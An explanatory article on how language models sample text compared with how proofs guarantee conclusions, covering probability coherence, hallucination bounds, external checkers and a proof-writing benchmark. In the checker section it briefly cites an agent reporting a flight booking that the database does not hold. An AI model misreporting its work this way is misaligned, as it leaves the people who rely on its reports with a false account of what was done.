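# Language model sampling, logical proof and the external checking of agent outputs

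## Sampling a text and proving a conclusion

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Chat assistants, coding tools and the automated systems that book flights or issue refunds all produce their output by choosing from these probabilities, one small piece of text at a time. A proof is a sequence of statements, each of which is either an assumption or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Both procedures can produce the same text, but only the rules of proof guarantee that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Engineers who want to rely on a model's output usually add an external check, and what that check can contribute depends on how sampling and proof work.

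### How a language model produces text

Language models operate on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are single tokens, but in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German sentence. A model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be negative and need not sum to any particular value.

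A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all of them:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and K is the vocabulary size. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through this calculation for a toy customer-service system with a vocabulary of four actions.

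| Token | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 12.182 | 0.637 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 3.857 | 0.202 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.142 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.019 |

The last column is a conditional distribution, written p(next token | text so far), where the bar means "given". Changing the text so far changes the whole column.

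To get the probability of a longer text, multiply. Jurafsky and Martin's example starts from the words "So long and thanks for". Their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, and once "all" has joined the text, it gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In general:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ | prompt) = p(w₁ | prompt) × p(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | prompt, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

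This product is why *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) can define a language model, in the traditional sense, as a probability distribution over finite strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of twenty tokens, by Hydari and Iqbal's count, so even an excellent answer usually has a small probability as an exact string. If each of twenty tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole string has a probability of only about 0.12.

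Decoding is the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text, and whoever runs the model chooses it separately. In *Virtual Machinations*, Meijer writes the model as a function from a sequence of tokens to a distribution over the next one, and treats decoding methods as heuristics applied on top. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. In the customer-service example, the computer generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.637 selects "look up the order", one from there to 0.839 selects "escalate the case", and only one above 0.981 selects "deny the request". The chosen token is added to the text, the model computes a new distribution, and the process repeats.

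Decoders can also reshape the distribution before they draw a token. Dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax sharpens or flattens the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

### How a proof reaches its conclusion

An argument has premises, which it assumes, and a conclusion. The premises entail the conclusion when the conclusion is true in every case where all the premises are. For example, the premises might be "if it rains, the road is wet" and "it rains". The simple statements "it rains" and "the road is wet" can be true or false in four combinations. Logicians count an "if … then" statement as false only when its first half is true and its second half is false.

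| It rains | The road is wet | If it rains, the road is wet | Both premises true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes |
| true | false | false | no |
| false | true | true | no |
| false | false | true | no |

Only the top row makes both premises true, and in that row the road is wet. So the premises entail "the road is wet". They don't entail "the road is slippery", even if that is likely, because both premises can be true when a wet road has good grip.

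Tables like this double in length with each added simple statement, and no finite table can cover claims about all numbers. Proofs avoid this problem by using inference rules, which apply to sentences based only on their form. The rule needed here is modus ponens, which lets us infer B from "if A then B" and A. The proof then has three lines.

1. If it rains, the road is wet. (premise)
2. It rains. (premise)
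3. The road is wet. (from 1 and 2, by modus ponens)

Modus ponens applied to lines 1 and 2 yields only line 3. Other rules could extend the proof, for instance to "it rains and the road is wet", but no sequence of rules leads from these premises to "the road is dry".

That last claim rests on a theorem. A proof system is sound if it derives a conclusion only when the premises entail it, so that no derivation leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Logicians prove soundness by showing that each rule preserves truth, which means that any chain of rules does too. Completeness is the converse property, that every conclusion the premises entail can be derived from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) presents both results for first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some".

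The guarantee is conditional on the premises, and a proof system has no way to check whether they are true. If it isn't raining, the three-line proof is still valid, but the road may be dry. Adding premises never invalidates a derivation. Line 3 still follows if we add "the council gritted the road this morning". It also follows if we add "the road is not wet", although the premises then contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

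### The same premises in a language model

In an invented example, a language model receives the two premises followed by the words "So the road is", and assigns a probability of 0.93 to "wet", 0.05 to "slippery", 0.015 to "closed" and 0.005 to "dry". Greedy decoding always picks "wet", while sampling picks "wet" in about 930 of 1,000 runs and "dry" in about five. A real model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and under a plain softmax each one is positive, because e raised to any finite power is positive. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so it is positive too. Sampling can therefore produce any finite string, including a fluent derivation of "the road is dry".

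Top-k and top-p sampling remove some options completely. If only the two highest-ranked tokens are kept, "dry" is removed but "slippery" stays, even though the premises entail neither. Both methods remove tokens by rank, which comes from learned scores. If a wrong word has the highest score, greedy decoding will produce it every time.

In a sound proof system, a theorem guarantees that if the premises of a derivation are true, its last line is true, regardless of the derivation's length or author. No such theorem exists for a sampler. It draws tokens using the probability of one string given another, and it can choose any next token whose probability is above zero after any reshaping, whether or not the resulting statement follows from the premises. A model may well have learned to put nearly all its probability on valid steps, but someone has to measure this for the particular model and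 prompt.

Reading 0.93 as the model's degree of belief that the road is wet requires some principle that connects the probabilities of tokens to beliefs about propositions. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes a simple method, which is to ask the model whether a statement holds and take the probability of the token "yes" as its strength of belief. The method works for any statement. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) raises an objection using the question of whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. "Yes" is only one of several tokens that affirm that he did, and some probability goes to tokens that neither affirm nor deny it.

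One could add up the probabilities of all the strings that mean the same thing. Wagner and Abend grant that this works for simple cases such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", but they doubt that it generalizes. It is unclear, for instance, where to count "probably heads". Even a perfect sum would give the probability that the model asserts something, which depends on what people tend to write as well as on the facts. For example, Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green.

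In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) prove a formal version of the gap. They show that whether a context settles the answer to a question and whether a model scores well on that question are separate properties, and that neither implies the other. They construct cases where the context forces a unique answer but the decoder puts most of its probability on other answers, and cases where the context leaves the answer open but the decoder reliably produces an answer that the scoring accepts. For example, the first premise of the rain example alone doesn't settle whether the road is wet, but a model that answers "yes" will score perfectly on a test whose answer key has "yes".

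A sampled text can still be a proof. A model that writes out the three numbered lines above has written a valid proof, because validity depends on the text and not on its origin. Far harder proofs are now routine. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (Runge, 2026) describes AI systems that have overtaken the best human mathematicians at proving results. These systems have a language model at their core and software for checking formal proofs among their tools. The difference between sampling a text and proving a conclusion is therefore not in what can be produced. A reader who has only the text and knows that a good model sampled it has evidence, perhaps very strong evidence, that the proof is valid. A guarantee requires somebody or something to check the steps.

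### Why checking is easier than finding

A proof in a formal language can be checked mechanically. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) describes a procedure that goes through the lines in order and checks whether each one matches an axiom. If a line doesn't, the procedure searches pairs of earlier lines for ones from which the line follows by a rule such as modus ponens. For k lines of length m, the total work grows no faster than k² × m. The procedure always stops with a yes or a no, and checking doesn't require understanding what the proof is about.

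Finding a proof is a search. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) roughly estimates that the time needed grows like b to the power D, where b is the number of options at each step and D is the number of steps to the goal. With ten options at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ paths. Practical provers reduce b by considering only a few promising premises at each step, but they may discard a needed premise and make the remaining route longer. A program can always determine whether a given text proves a given statement, but for a sufficiently rich formal system, no program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. A program that tries every possible proof in turn will never stop if there is none.

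Because of this asymmetry, one party can find a proof and others can check it without trusting that party. *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* (2015) applies this idea to rules of exchange, such as those of an auction, whose designers want to convince participants that honesty is in their interest. Constructing the proof may take human help and be a research contribution, but it happens only once, and each participant can then check the proof quickly. A language model can take the designer's place, and it doesn't matter that it works by sampling.

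The asymmetry depends on the rules being ordinary finite ones. *Proof Verification Can Be Hard!* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) describes a rule that draws a conclusion about all numbers from a program that is supposed to output a separate proof for each number. To check one use of that rule, a machine would have to establish that the program halts with a correct proof for each of infinitely many numbers, which no machine can do in general.

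### Agents, checkers and success rates

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools and receives their results. The model generates text, and a surrounding program reads part of that text as a call to a tool, such as a web search or a payment. The program executes the call and adds the result to the context, and the model generates again. Meijer's weather example shows why the surrounding program is needed. When asked about the weather in Palo Alto, the model writes a call to a weather service and then makes up the service's reply. The program has to cut the model off, run the real service and insert its answer, "Sunny and 80°F".

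A checker is any procedure outside the model's own generation that accepts or rejects an output. It can be a proof checker, a set of software tests, a rule about permitted payments, a person or another model. A false accept is a wrong output that the checker passes, and a false reject is a correct output that it refuses. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the AI company Anthropic, contains examples of both. An agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, and a checker that reads only the report will falsely accept it. The guide's example of a false reject is a coding benchmark in which some tests looked for a script at a file path that the task had never mentioned, so an agent could write a correct script and fail.

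Soundness also applies to checkers. A sound checker never accepts anything that fails the standard it checks against. Soundness alone doesn't make a checker useful, since one that rejects everything is also sound.

A sampler can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so a single trial is weak evidence of an agent's reliability, and testers report two rates. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, these are 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pᵏ. For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, three attempts give a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. The first rate matters to a mathematician who needs only one proof and has a checker to pick out the attempt that worked, while the second matters to a customer-service department, which needs the agent to succeed every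 time.

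## Why learned probabilities need not obey logic

A language model gets its probabilities from text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, software adjusts the model to give higher probability to the tokens that actually came next in an enormous collection of documents. It does this by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts x, where p̂(x) is the probability the model assigns to x. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss for its text, and a token that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.

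Each term in the loss depends on one context and the token that followed it, so no term compares the model's answers to two different prompts. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, illustrate this with the sentence "When driving, it is not safe to drink alcohol". Training on it makes "alcohol" more probable after "When driving, it is not safe to drink", but doesn't directly make "alcohol" less probable after "When driving, it is safe to drink".

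A model can still learn the contrast indirectly, because its training text contains many sentences of both kinds. In one of their examples, a small model gives "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and about 0.00003 after "A computer is an". But pretrained models did poorly overall on their tests of negation, mutual exclusion and consistency, and larger models did worse than smaller ones on some constraints.

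More text doesn't always help either. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves this for a corpus with two authors, one who always asserts a certain claim and one who always denies it. Suppose each writes half the text, with 80% of the first author's writing formal and 80% of the second's informal. A model that has learned this corpus perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.8 when the question is formal and 0.2 when it is informal. A trader could buy a bet on the claim at 0.2, sell the same bet at 0.8 and keep 0.6 whether or not the claim is true.

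Style is evidence about which author is writing, so one could object that the model has made no mistake. Dragonevskiy agrees, but points out that when people put questions to a finished model, their style is not evidence about the claim. The loss rewards only imitation of the corpus, which is a different goal from giving the same answer to every phrasing. Within either style, this perfect learner's probabilities for the claim and its denial add up to 1, so violations within a single style must come from imperfect learning.

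### What coherent probabilities must satisfy

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives three axioms for sentences: no probability is negative, every logical truth has probability 1, and if two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Since "A or not A" is a logical truth, and A and not A can't both be true, P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

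If A entails B, then P(B) is at least P(A). For example, a figure can't be more likely to be square than to have four sides. Edgington (1995) derives this rule in *The Logic of Uncertainty* from the fact that "A and not B" is impossible and so has probability zero. All of A's probability therefore lies in cases where B is true, and B may be true in other cases too.

Most arguments have several premises, and a person may have doubts about each. The philosopher Ernest Adams studied how much of this doubt can reach the conclusion. Adams and Levine define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. What is now known as Adams's result, which Patrick Suppes first established in 1966, is that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion C can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises:

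1 − P(C) ≤ (1 − P(A₁)) + … + (1 − P(Aₙ))

Edgington proves the two-premise case with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. If both matches lie lengthwise in the box, they must overlap by at least 0.7. The lengths stand for the probabilities of the premises, and the overlap for the probability that both are true. The conclusion is true whenever both premises are, so its probability is at least 0.7. Repeating the step extends the proof to any number of premises.

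Suppose that "if it rains, the road is wet" and "it rains" each have a probability of 0.95. Then "the road is wet" must have a probability of at least 0.90. It also can't exceed 0.95, because "the road is wet" entails "if it rains, the road is wet". A probability of 0.6 or 0.99 would therefore be incoherent.

The conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability falls as uncertain premises are added, and with twenty premises at 0.95 it reaches zero. In a lottery with a million tickets, each statement "ticket n won't win" is almost certain, but together they entail that no ticket wins, which is false. If the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, some coherent assignment of probabilities reaches Adams's limit exactly, so no general rule can guarantee the conclusion a higher probability.

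Incoherent probabilities cause practical problems. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) considers a system that puts the probability that a claim is supported at 0.7 and the probability that it isn't at 0.6. If the system bought a bet on each statement at those prices, with each bet paying 1 if won, it would spend 1.30 and get back exactly 1. In an automated pipeline that acts on any probability above 0.5, the outcome would depend on whether an engineer asked if the claim was supported or if it was unsupported.

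### How far models depart from coherence

Li and colleagues measured such violations on 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In 100 items, the label describes how a hypothesis relates to a premise (entailment, neutral or contradiction). In the other 60, it describes what passages from a medical paper imply for a research question. For each label X, they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and, in a separate request, "Is it true that the label is not X?", which gave 480 pairs of answers. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1, and the violation is the distance between their sum and 1.

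They put these questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, and to Jev, a specialized model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. A language model has no single probability for an answer, so they obtained Qwen's probabilities in two ways.

- For the first-token readout, they told the model to answer with one word and looked at the distribution over its next token. They took the 100 most probable tokens, added up the probabilities of those that spell "yes" and of those that spell "no", and rescaled the two totals to sum to 1.
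- For the verbalized readout, they asked the model to write out a probability for "yes" and one for "no" as numbers, and rescaled those.

| System and readout | Mean violation | Average sum minus 1 | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | −0.264 | 196 of 480 | 4 of 480 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, verbalized | 0.122 | +0.054 | 10 of 480 | 47 of 480 |
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 1 of 480 | 31 of 480 |

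The two readouts of Qwen use the same weights but err in opposite directions. For questions about the label "entailment", the first-token readout gave "yes" an average probability of 0.11 for the plain question and only 0.42 for the negated one. The verbalized readout was closer to coherent but very coarse, and 70% of its answers were either 0.95 or 0.05. A figure such as 0.293 therefore describes a model together with a readout, so neither figure for Qwen can be taken simply as what the model "believes".

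Jev did best, but its probabilities aren't coherent either. Repeating identical requests showed that random variation would explain a violation of only about 0.013. When Li and colleagues asked about the three labels separately, Jev's probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, compared with 0.71 for Qwen's first-token readout.

These numbers come from one general-purpose language model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Li and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-5 satisfied P(A) + P(not A) = 1 almost perfectly. Some of the violation may also reflect a general sensitivity to wording, since Qwen's answers for "not X" and "either Y or Z", which mean the same here, differed by 0.106 on average.

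*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) used only probabilities that the models wrote out. Each model read a short scenario and gave a whole number from 0 to 100 with a sentence or two of reasoning, once for the probability of success and once for failure. For a student facing an exam, GPT-5.4 gave 72 for passing and 20 for not passing, which add up to 92 instead of 100. Over 60 scenarios, however, its pairs exceeded 100 by 10.0 points on average. Across 16 models, the average sum ranged from 7.7 points below 100 to 16.6 above. When a scenario stated the relevant rate, the models repeated it and the discrepancy disappeared.

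Cho and Koshiyama's score is better evidence of incoherence than of optimism or pessimism. It adds the numbers a model gives for success and failure, then subtracts 100. They interpret a positive score as optimism and a negative score as pessimism, but swapping the two numbers leaves the score unchanged. A model that gives high numbers to everything would also count as optimistic.

They also tested five models for conjunction errors, which consist of rating "A and B" as more probable than A, even though "A and B" entails A. Three of the models made no such errors in English, Haiku 4.5 made them 5% of the time, and Mistral Large 10%. Results were much worse on a dose-response test, where successive versions of a scenario add evidence pointing one way and the model's probability should move in that direction. In English it moved the wrong way in 27.8% to 33.3% of cases, and in Japanese one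 model reached 47%. These reversals are weaker evidence of incoherence than conjunction errors are, because the axioms of probability don't determine which facts favor an outcome. A model that interprets a piece of evidence differently from the test's designers can fail without contradicting itself.

Even small violations matter in a long argument. Dragonevskiy extends Adams's result to probabilities that may miss the required bound by up to δ at each step. If an argument starts from a premise with probability 0.99 and each of its ten steps uses one further premise at 0.99, coherent probabilities would keep the conclusion at 0.89 or above. If each step can miss the bound by 0.02, the guaranteed minimum drops to 0.69.

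Even if a model's probabilities were coherent, its text could still contain wrong statements, because a decoder has to turn those probabilities into tokens. Alpay and Alakkad treat this as a separate source of error. They call a decoder ε-faithful to a requirement if, when the context settles that requirement, the decoder breaks it with probability at most ε. In the earlier rain example, the premises rule out "dry" but plain sampling picks it with probability 0.005, so ε must be at least 0.005.

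The formal definition doesn't capture that intended idea. It counts rule-breaking outputs only in situations where, by assumption, no output breaks the rule, so every decoder passes with ε = 0. A useful version would count how often the decoder emits something that the context excludes, and that rate has to be measured.

### Why fitting the text well produces errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that, under certain assumptions, a model that fits its training text well will produce plausible falsehoods even if that text contains none.

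Their proof compares generating text with a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Half of the examples in the task are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The task is to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as the classifier if we label a text valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Let err_iiv be the share of examples that this classifier gets wrong, and err the probability that a text sampled from the model is an error. Then

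err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the model and the training distribution in how much probability each puts on texts above the threshold.

The classifier can accept errors or reject valid texts, and both mistakes correspond to errors the model generates. If it accepts some of the texts in E, each has a probability above 1/|E|, so their total probability under the model is at least their share of E. If it rejects some valid texts, their share of the training distribution lies below the threshold, and the model must put the same amount of probability there, to within δ. Valid texts below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors. The factor of 2 cancels the half weight that each kind of text has in the mixture.

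For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and δ is 0.02, the bound is

err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 1/364 − 0.02 ≈ 0.177

so at least 17.7% of the generated statements are false.

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. One can multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a common factor and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. As that factor moves away from 1, the loss changes at a rate of magnitude δ. If δ were large, this simple adjustment would reduce the loss, so training would tend to make it, provided that the model is flexible enough.

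Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least about 20% wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that occur once in a sample to estimate how likely the next item is to be new. Here, a new item is a person whose birthday was not in the training data, so the model can only guess the date.

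The full theorem, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, also subtracts 2/|E|, δ and a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 364 wrong dates, a δ of zero and a billion examples, the 20% becomes 18.9%. With a million examples it becomes only 7.7%, so the simple version of the claim is accurate only with a lot of training data.

The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each question has one randomly assigned answer that can be written only one way, and that users ask the same mix of questions as appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect models to make more errors in practice, because real data contain mistakes and most facts can be worded in many ways.

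A finished product can still avoid errors, because the bound concerns base models. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and declines everything else. Both fit the training text badly and have a large δ. Later training can move a model towards this behaviour. Kalai and colleagues think that the usual tests discourage it, since nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one gains 1, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

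### Calibration and validity

A model that gives each possible birthday of an unknown person a probability of 1/365 is coherent, and across many such people its probabilities match the facts. But if it samples an answer, it is wrong 364 times out of 365. A model with good probabilities can still give mostly wrong answers because probabilities can be accurate about how often something is true without determining whether it is true in a particular case.

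A model is calibrated if 80% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 80% are true, and likewise for every other percentage. Validity is a property of arguments, and an inference step is either valid or invalid. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 proposed inference steps an 80% probability of being valid, about 20 of them are invalid, and the probabilities don't distinguish them from the valid ones. Conversely, a valid argument can have a conclusion that deserves a low probability if its premises are doubtful.

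Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. Suppose half of 100 claims are true, and a model answers 0.5 whenever it is asked whether a claim is true. Asked whether a claim is false, it answers 1 for every false claim and 0 for every true one. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, but the two answers for each claim add up to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1. Coherent answers can also be uninformative. Li and colleagues note that a system could answer 1/3 to every "is the label X?" and 2/3 to every "is the label not X?", which would satisfy every identity in their test but give no information about any item.

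### Training for coherence

The ordinary loss has no term that links different prompts, but developers can add one. Richardson and colleagues show that their consistency scores can also serve as losses, because a score for how well a model satisfies a logical formula changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. According to Dragonevskiy, earlier work on logically consistent language models tied the extra loss to fixed sets of facts and rules. Dragonevskiy's own method penalizes the model by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from its answers to related questions.

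In the first version of this training, the trader's guaranteed profit from negation pairs fell by a factor of about 100, but half of the runs collapsed into uninformative answers, much like always saying 1/3 and 2/3. Dragonevskiy then added a term that rewards calibration, which prevented the collapse without reducing accuracy on the task. The calibration term alone cut negation violations by a factor of about 2.4, so most but not all of the improvement came from the trader. The improvement also held for a phrasing of negation not used in training and for a second family of models.

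Probabilities can be made coherent without losing accuracy, because moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones reduces their squared distance from the truth, whatever the facts are. For example, if a claim and its negation are given probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45. The squared distance falls from 0.45 to 0.405 if the claim is true, and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it is false.

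Training that isn't aimed at coherence can increase or reduce it. Cho and Koshiyama compared base models with their chat versions. The average excess over 100 points fell from 16.1 to almost exactly zero for Qwen3-14B, but rose from 1.9 to 21.9 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Dragonevskiy's experiments also show that a good coherence score can be misleading. In the largest model he trained, with 7 billion parameters, coherence violations were close to zero, but on most items the model's probabilities had moved close to 0 or 1. A model that gives 1 to a falsehood and 0 to its negation is coherent, and Dragonevskiy reports that the training did not correct factual errors. The training also covers only small groups of related claims. Checking every pair or triple is quick, but deciding whether a large set of probabilities is coherent as a whole is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

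## How reliably models write valid proofs

Even perfectly coherent probabilities wouldn't show whether a model can write a valid proof. The direct test is to have it write one and have a program check every line. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models this way in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks in which models write proofs, check them or fill in missing parts. The problems use bare symbols instead of facts about the world, so a model can't succeed by recall alone.

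### Proofs that a program can check

ProofGrid's proof languages are small enough to explain in a prompt. In the simplest one, a typical line states a formula and lists up to five available formulas from which it follows. The symbol "~" means "not", and "==>" means "if … then". Here are five premises of one problem and the first four lines of a proof:

```
premise-1: A1
premise-2: ~A2 ==> ~A1
premise-3: A2 ==> A3
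premise-4: ~A4 ==> ~A3
premise-5: ~A5 ==> ~A4

A2 from premise-1, premise-2;
A3 from A2, premise-3;
A4 from A3, premise-4;
A5 from A4, premise-5;
```

The first line is valid because A1 would be false if A2 were false, and premise-1 states A1. The proof then reaches its goal, A8, with four more lines and three more premises. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models found exactly this eight-line proof. Vampire, a conventional theorem prover, produced one about twice as long.

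For each line, the checker tests whether the listed formulas are available at that point and entail the new one. In one failed proof, GPT-5.2 derived A15 from "A16 or A15", which is invalid because A16 could be true and A15 false. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro derived A4 from "if A4, then A10" and A10. In the rain example, the same mistake would be concluding that it is raining because the road is wet.

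The table gives the percentage of proofs accepted in three groups of problems.

| Model | PL1, strict | PL1, lenient | PL3, lenient | PL4, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 35 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 26 | 49 | 8 | 4 |
| o4-mini | 30 | 57 | 6 | 7 |
| o3 | 53 | 80 | 22 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 94 | 33 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 98 | 53 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 99 | 44 | 14 |
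| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 99 | 72 | 71 |

PL1 has 400 fairly easy problems in a richer language with named rules such as modus ponens. Three quarters of them involve at most three simple statements, which can be true or false in at most eight combinations. PL3 has 300 problems in the language shown above, most of them much harder. The problems in PL4 are easy again, but the model may use only modus ponens and three axiom templates, and it can't make temporary assumptions.

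The strict checker accepts a proof only if it follows the rules of the language exactly. The lenient checker repairs slips such as missing brackets, ignores many misapplied rules as long as the conclusion follows, and reports the first error it can't repair or ignore. The lenient checker raised scores on PL1 by 19 points on average. In one typical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained a correct argument in English but split a formula of the form "p and q and r" in the wrong place.

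Arkoudas and Batzoglou use the lenient scores to judge whether a model can find an argument. The strict scores are more relevant when a model's output goes straight into a proof checker, because an ordinary checker doesn't repair proofs. Some failures also involve faulty reasoning, not just notation. GPT-5's plan for one PL1 problem was to derive A from "not C, or A" without any way of ruling out "not C".

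Size doesn't explain most of PL3's difficulty, since some of its easiest problem types have the largest instances. No model reached 40% on a type that hides a counting argument. In these problems, some formulas require at least half of certain links in a network to be selected, and others allow at most half. Any small group of formulas can be satisfied together, and the contradiction appears only when one counts across the whole network.

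But on the same benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out from the bare symbols that more than a dozen problems encoded the coloring of a network with three colors. In one of them, it based its proof on four points that were all linked to each other and so needed four different colors.

The low scores on PL4 show that accuracy depends heavily on the form of the proof. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99% on PL1 but 14% on PL4, even though the PL4 problems are shorter on average.

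Stronger models have appeared since these tests, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, so the table probably understates what models can do now. Models were already improving quickly while Arkoudas and Batzoglou were building the benchmark. When they began in late 2024, they worried that PL1 might be too hard, but in less than a year the best models handled it easily.

### Steps that a model rejects when it sees them alone

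Many of the invalid steps in PL3 are so simple that one would expect a strong model to notice them. To test this, Arkoudas and Batzoglou took nine of the best models and picked one invalid step from each proof that contained any. They then asked the model that had written the step whether its conclusion followed. In all 928 cases the model correctly answered that it didn't. The models also supplied counterexamples, which they couldn't have done by rejecting everything they saw. Each model's average difficulty rating for these questions was below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

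Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic instability and measure it with an Epistemic Stability Index:

ESI = 1 − log(1 + γf) / log(1 + γ)

Here f is the share of a model's 300 proofs that contain a step the model rejects when asked about it separately. The constant γ, set to 5, controls how heavily the index penalizes a small number of contradictions. The index ranges from 0, for a model that contradicts itself in every proof, to 1, for a model that never does. For GPT-5.2, f is 58/300, or 0.193, which gives an index of 0.62.

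| Model | Self-contradicting proofs, of 300 | Share | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 114 | 38% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Grok-4 | 82 | 27% | 0.52 |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |

The share is easier to interpret than the index, which is not a probability because it includes a logarithm. GPT-5.2's share is 19%, but Arkoudas and Batzoglou read the index as a probability and conclude that a proof by GPT-5.2 has a nearly 40% chance of contradicting the model's own judgments. A proof is more likely than not to be contradictory only for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though they say this is true of more than half of these models.

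The index also gives an advantage to models that return an empty proof when they can't solve a problem, because an empty proof has no steps to reject. Claude Opus 4.5 solved twice as many PL3 problems as o3 but has a lower score. o3 often returned empty proofs for problems it couldn't solve, sometimes with a note that the problem was too complex. An empty proof is better for a user than an invalid one, but it isn't evidence of stable reasoning.

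Models write few invalid lines in their proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou estimate that about 0.9% of GPT-5.2's lines in PL3 contain a logical error, compared with 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.0% for GPT-5. But a single invalid line makes a proof fail, so even these error rates invalidate many long proofs.

It isn't clear why models write steps that they can recognize as wrong. When Gemini 3.1 Pro derived A4 from A10, the premise just before the one it cited would have justified the step, so the model may have confused the two premises. Arkoudas and Batzoglou doubt that such mix-ups explain most of the errors. They think models fail to apply their knowledge of single steps while managing a long proof.

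### Length and confidence

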